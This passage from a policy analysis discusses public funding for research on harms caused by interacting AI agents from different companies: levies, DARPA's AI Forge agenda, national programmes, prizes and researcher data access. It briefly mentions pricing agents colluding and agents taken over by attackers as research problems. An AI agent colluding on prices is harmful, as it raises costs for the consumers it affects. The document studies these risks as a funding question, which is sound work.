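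A charge on computing power would be simple to collect, but it would also fall on companies whose models never interact with other companies' agents. A charge on transactions between different companies' agents would be better targeted and would slightly discourage the risky activity, but it would require shared records that companies don't yet keep.

Oil spill research offers a precedent for public funding. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the oil industry voluntarily promised research but delivered little of it. The US government also began taxing oil by the barrel for a fund that pays mainly for clean-ups and damages, but also for some research. Congress provided much less for that research than the law allowed, so taxing an industry doesn't guarantee that the money reaches researchers.

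A levy shouldn't replace liability. The project only halves the harm, and the firms need a reason to reduce the remaining $75 million.

#### Governments lack models, computing power and staff

Some research needs access that money can't buy, such as access to unreleased models or to records of how agents behave with real customers. One response is to involve AI companies in the research programme. *AI Forge* (DARPA, 2026) sets out the research agenda for a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The programme promises university researchers access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use. Eight of those companies attended the workshop that helped set the agenda.

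Much work on interacting agents needs no special access, as Andon Labs showed by running three companies' models in one simulated market. Here a shortage of trained people may be the tighter limit, as it was for some of OpenSSL's contracts. A sudden rise in safety grants could raise a few specialists' salaries without producing much more research. The shortage should ease with time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in non-defence funding led to more science and engineering doctorates and more working researchers.

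#### Officials may choose the wrong projects

Officials will sometimes choose badly, as American defence agencies did with OpenSSL, but they don't have to be right every time. If each project costs $30 million and a successful one prevents $75 million of harm, the programme breaks even when two projects in five succeed, or one in two if the cost of taxation is included.

The NIH results are encouraging because they depend on applications close to the funding cut-off, so even research that reviewers had rated as borderline led to private patents. However, reviewers of research on AI agents have very few past results to draw on, unlike medical reviewers, who have decades of them.

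Who advises the officials also matters, because companies know which problems are real but may steer a public agenda away from research that could be used against them in court. Innovation Growth Lab notes that researchers have hardly examined how governments set research priorities or who influences them.

#### The results may speed up AI

Much safety research also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. For instance, better methods for working out how a model reaches its answers may help developers build more powerful systems as well as oversee them. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

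They think work such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures is easier to separate from capabilities than research on reliability or on aligning very advanced systems.

A government can partly avoid this problem by looking for neglected research, because the work most likely to speed up AI tends to improve products, and companies are most likely to fund that work themselves. Some projects could still have both good and bad effects. For example, research on how agents reach agreements could prevent misunderstandings between a buyer and a supplier, but it could also help competing sellers' agents collude more reliably. A funder would need to assess such projects individually.

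#### Each country may wait for others to pay

Published findings cross borders, so countries can free ride just as companies can. Blomquist and colleagues add that a government may hold back on safety if it fears that a rival will spend the same money on military AI or on gaining an economic advantage.

The arithmetic for countries is similar to that for firms, with a country's share of the harm replacing a firm's share of the liability. If five countries each suffer a fifth of the $75 million, each would gain $15 million from the project and none would fund it alone. A country that suffered 60 per cent would gain $45 million and would fund it even if taxation raised the cost to $37.5 million. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do.

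Large countries have more reason to fund safety research than large companies do, because a government also counts its citizens' uncompensated losses. A country that suffers half of the harm would gain $37.5 million from the project, twice as much as a firm with half of the liability and an even chance of having to pay. Many harms, such as higher prices on a national marketplace, also stay mostly within one country, whose government then has little reason to wait for others to fund the research.

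Countries can share the cost of research that nobody will fund alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on breakthroughs that everyone could use, such as methods for proving that software behaves as intended. They contrast this with basic monitoring, which every country with AI developers needs because one careless country can endanger the rest. They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good could make the leading developers seem less responsible for it, and that companies may invest less if everyone expects them to give away what they discover.

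### What governments fund now

Governments already pay for AI safety research, but they seldom report separately how much they spend on harms involving several developers. Any estimate of that share is a judgement based on each programme's research aims.

| Programme | Amount | Bearing on multi-developer harms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects | Small; mostly about keeping AI systems to their intended goals |
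| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | £8.5 million announced in 2024 | Moderate; about AI's effects on wider systems such as finance and healthcare |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Small; about mathematical guarantees for AI in critical uses |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | About £50 million | Large; about secure dealings between different parties' agents |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | Moderate; includes work on standards for agents |
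| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million per project | Two of 15 research challenges, or three on a generous count |
| European Commission, AI safety contracts | About €9 million offered in 2025 | Small; mostly about testing advanced models for dangerous abilities |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Some cover several years, the CAISI amount also paid for setting up the organisation, and the European contracts fund technical help for regulators more than new research.

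Britain stands out because of ARIA, its agency for ambitious research. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme alone is several times as large as the joint funding call that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026, which ARIA also supports. Companies might eventually have paid for some of the programme's work, because businesses can use secure ways for agents to identify each other and make deals, but they have no similar use for research on collusion or on many small contributions to one harm.

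#### AI Forge

The AI Forge agenda rests on an argument similar to the one for multi-developer harms. DARPA writes that some national security problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them and they remain underfunded. The argument depends on the small market for meeting the military's unusual needs, not on liability or divided blame.

The agenda has five research challenges in each of three areas: interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Two of the 15 directly concern multi-developer harms. One is how to keep a group of agents working together when an enemy has taken over some of them. The other is how to stop errors building up along the supply chain from a general-purpose model to a finished system. The proposed solution is a verifiable record of where each part came from, including parts that other AI agents wrote. Such a record would help trace faults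 in products like the healthcare app described earlier.

A third challenge could matter more for liability. DARPA wants methods for finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. If these methods worked for agents from several companies, victims could prove more of their cases, and companies would expect to pay for more of the harm they cause.

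The agenda leaves out important cases. Its challenge on groups of agents focuses on attackers, but pricing agents can collude and shopping agents can cause price swings without anyone attacking them.

Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. Funding one project at the top of that range on each of the two closest challenges would cost $6 million, less than the DeepMind call. The short timetable is also a drawback. Innovation Growth Lab cites life sciences research finding that long, flexible grants encourage more exploratory work than short or tightly specified ones, and companies are most likely to neglect that kind of work.

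AI Forge's defence setting could limit its benefits if results became secret, as Fieldhouse and Mertens suspect has happened with much military research. But university teams normally want to publish, and DARPA says it hopes the results will benefit the entire field, so AI Forge may share its results more widely than past defence research has.

### Grants, government laboratories, prizes and access

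A government that decides to pay for research can do so in several ways, which suit different problems.

Grants suit open-ended questions, such as what causes miscommunication between agents from different companies. Researchers receive money before anyone knows what they will find, and the funder can require them to publish. The government bears the risk that the research fails, and it must choose between proposals based on what applicants promise.

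A government laboratory can do work that outside researchers can't. The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models before release, and a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to officials bound by secrecy than to a university. A permanent staff can also repeat a test on each new generation of models, which grant-funded researchers often have little reason to do. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a laboratory that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them.

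Prizes pay only for success. Suppose a government wants a test that predicts which pairs of agents will collude, and each team has a one-in-three chance of producing one for $10 million. A team with no competitors would need a prize of more than $30 million to expect a profit, and small teams may not be able to risk $10 million at all. If several teams compete, each is less likely to win, so the prize would have to be larger still. The judges also need a clear measure of success. They could check a test's predictions against agents the teams had never seen, but an explanation of why collusion happens would be much harder to judge.

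The law could require companies to let approved researchers test the companies' agents together and study the records of what those agents did. This would cost taxpayers little. The European Union already has a similar rule for the largest online platforms, which must give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society. If access cost each of the three firms $1 million but saved researchers $10 million on building an artificial marketplace, the project's total cost would fall from $30 million to $23 million.

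With access to companies' logs, researchers would also find problems that simulations miss, because real customers give their agents instructions that researchers wouldn't think of. Companies would worry about trade secrets and customers' privacy, so the researchers might have to work on the companies' own computers and publish only totals. A professor with permission to study three companies' logs would still need a grant to hire people to read them.
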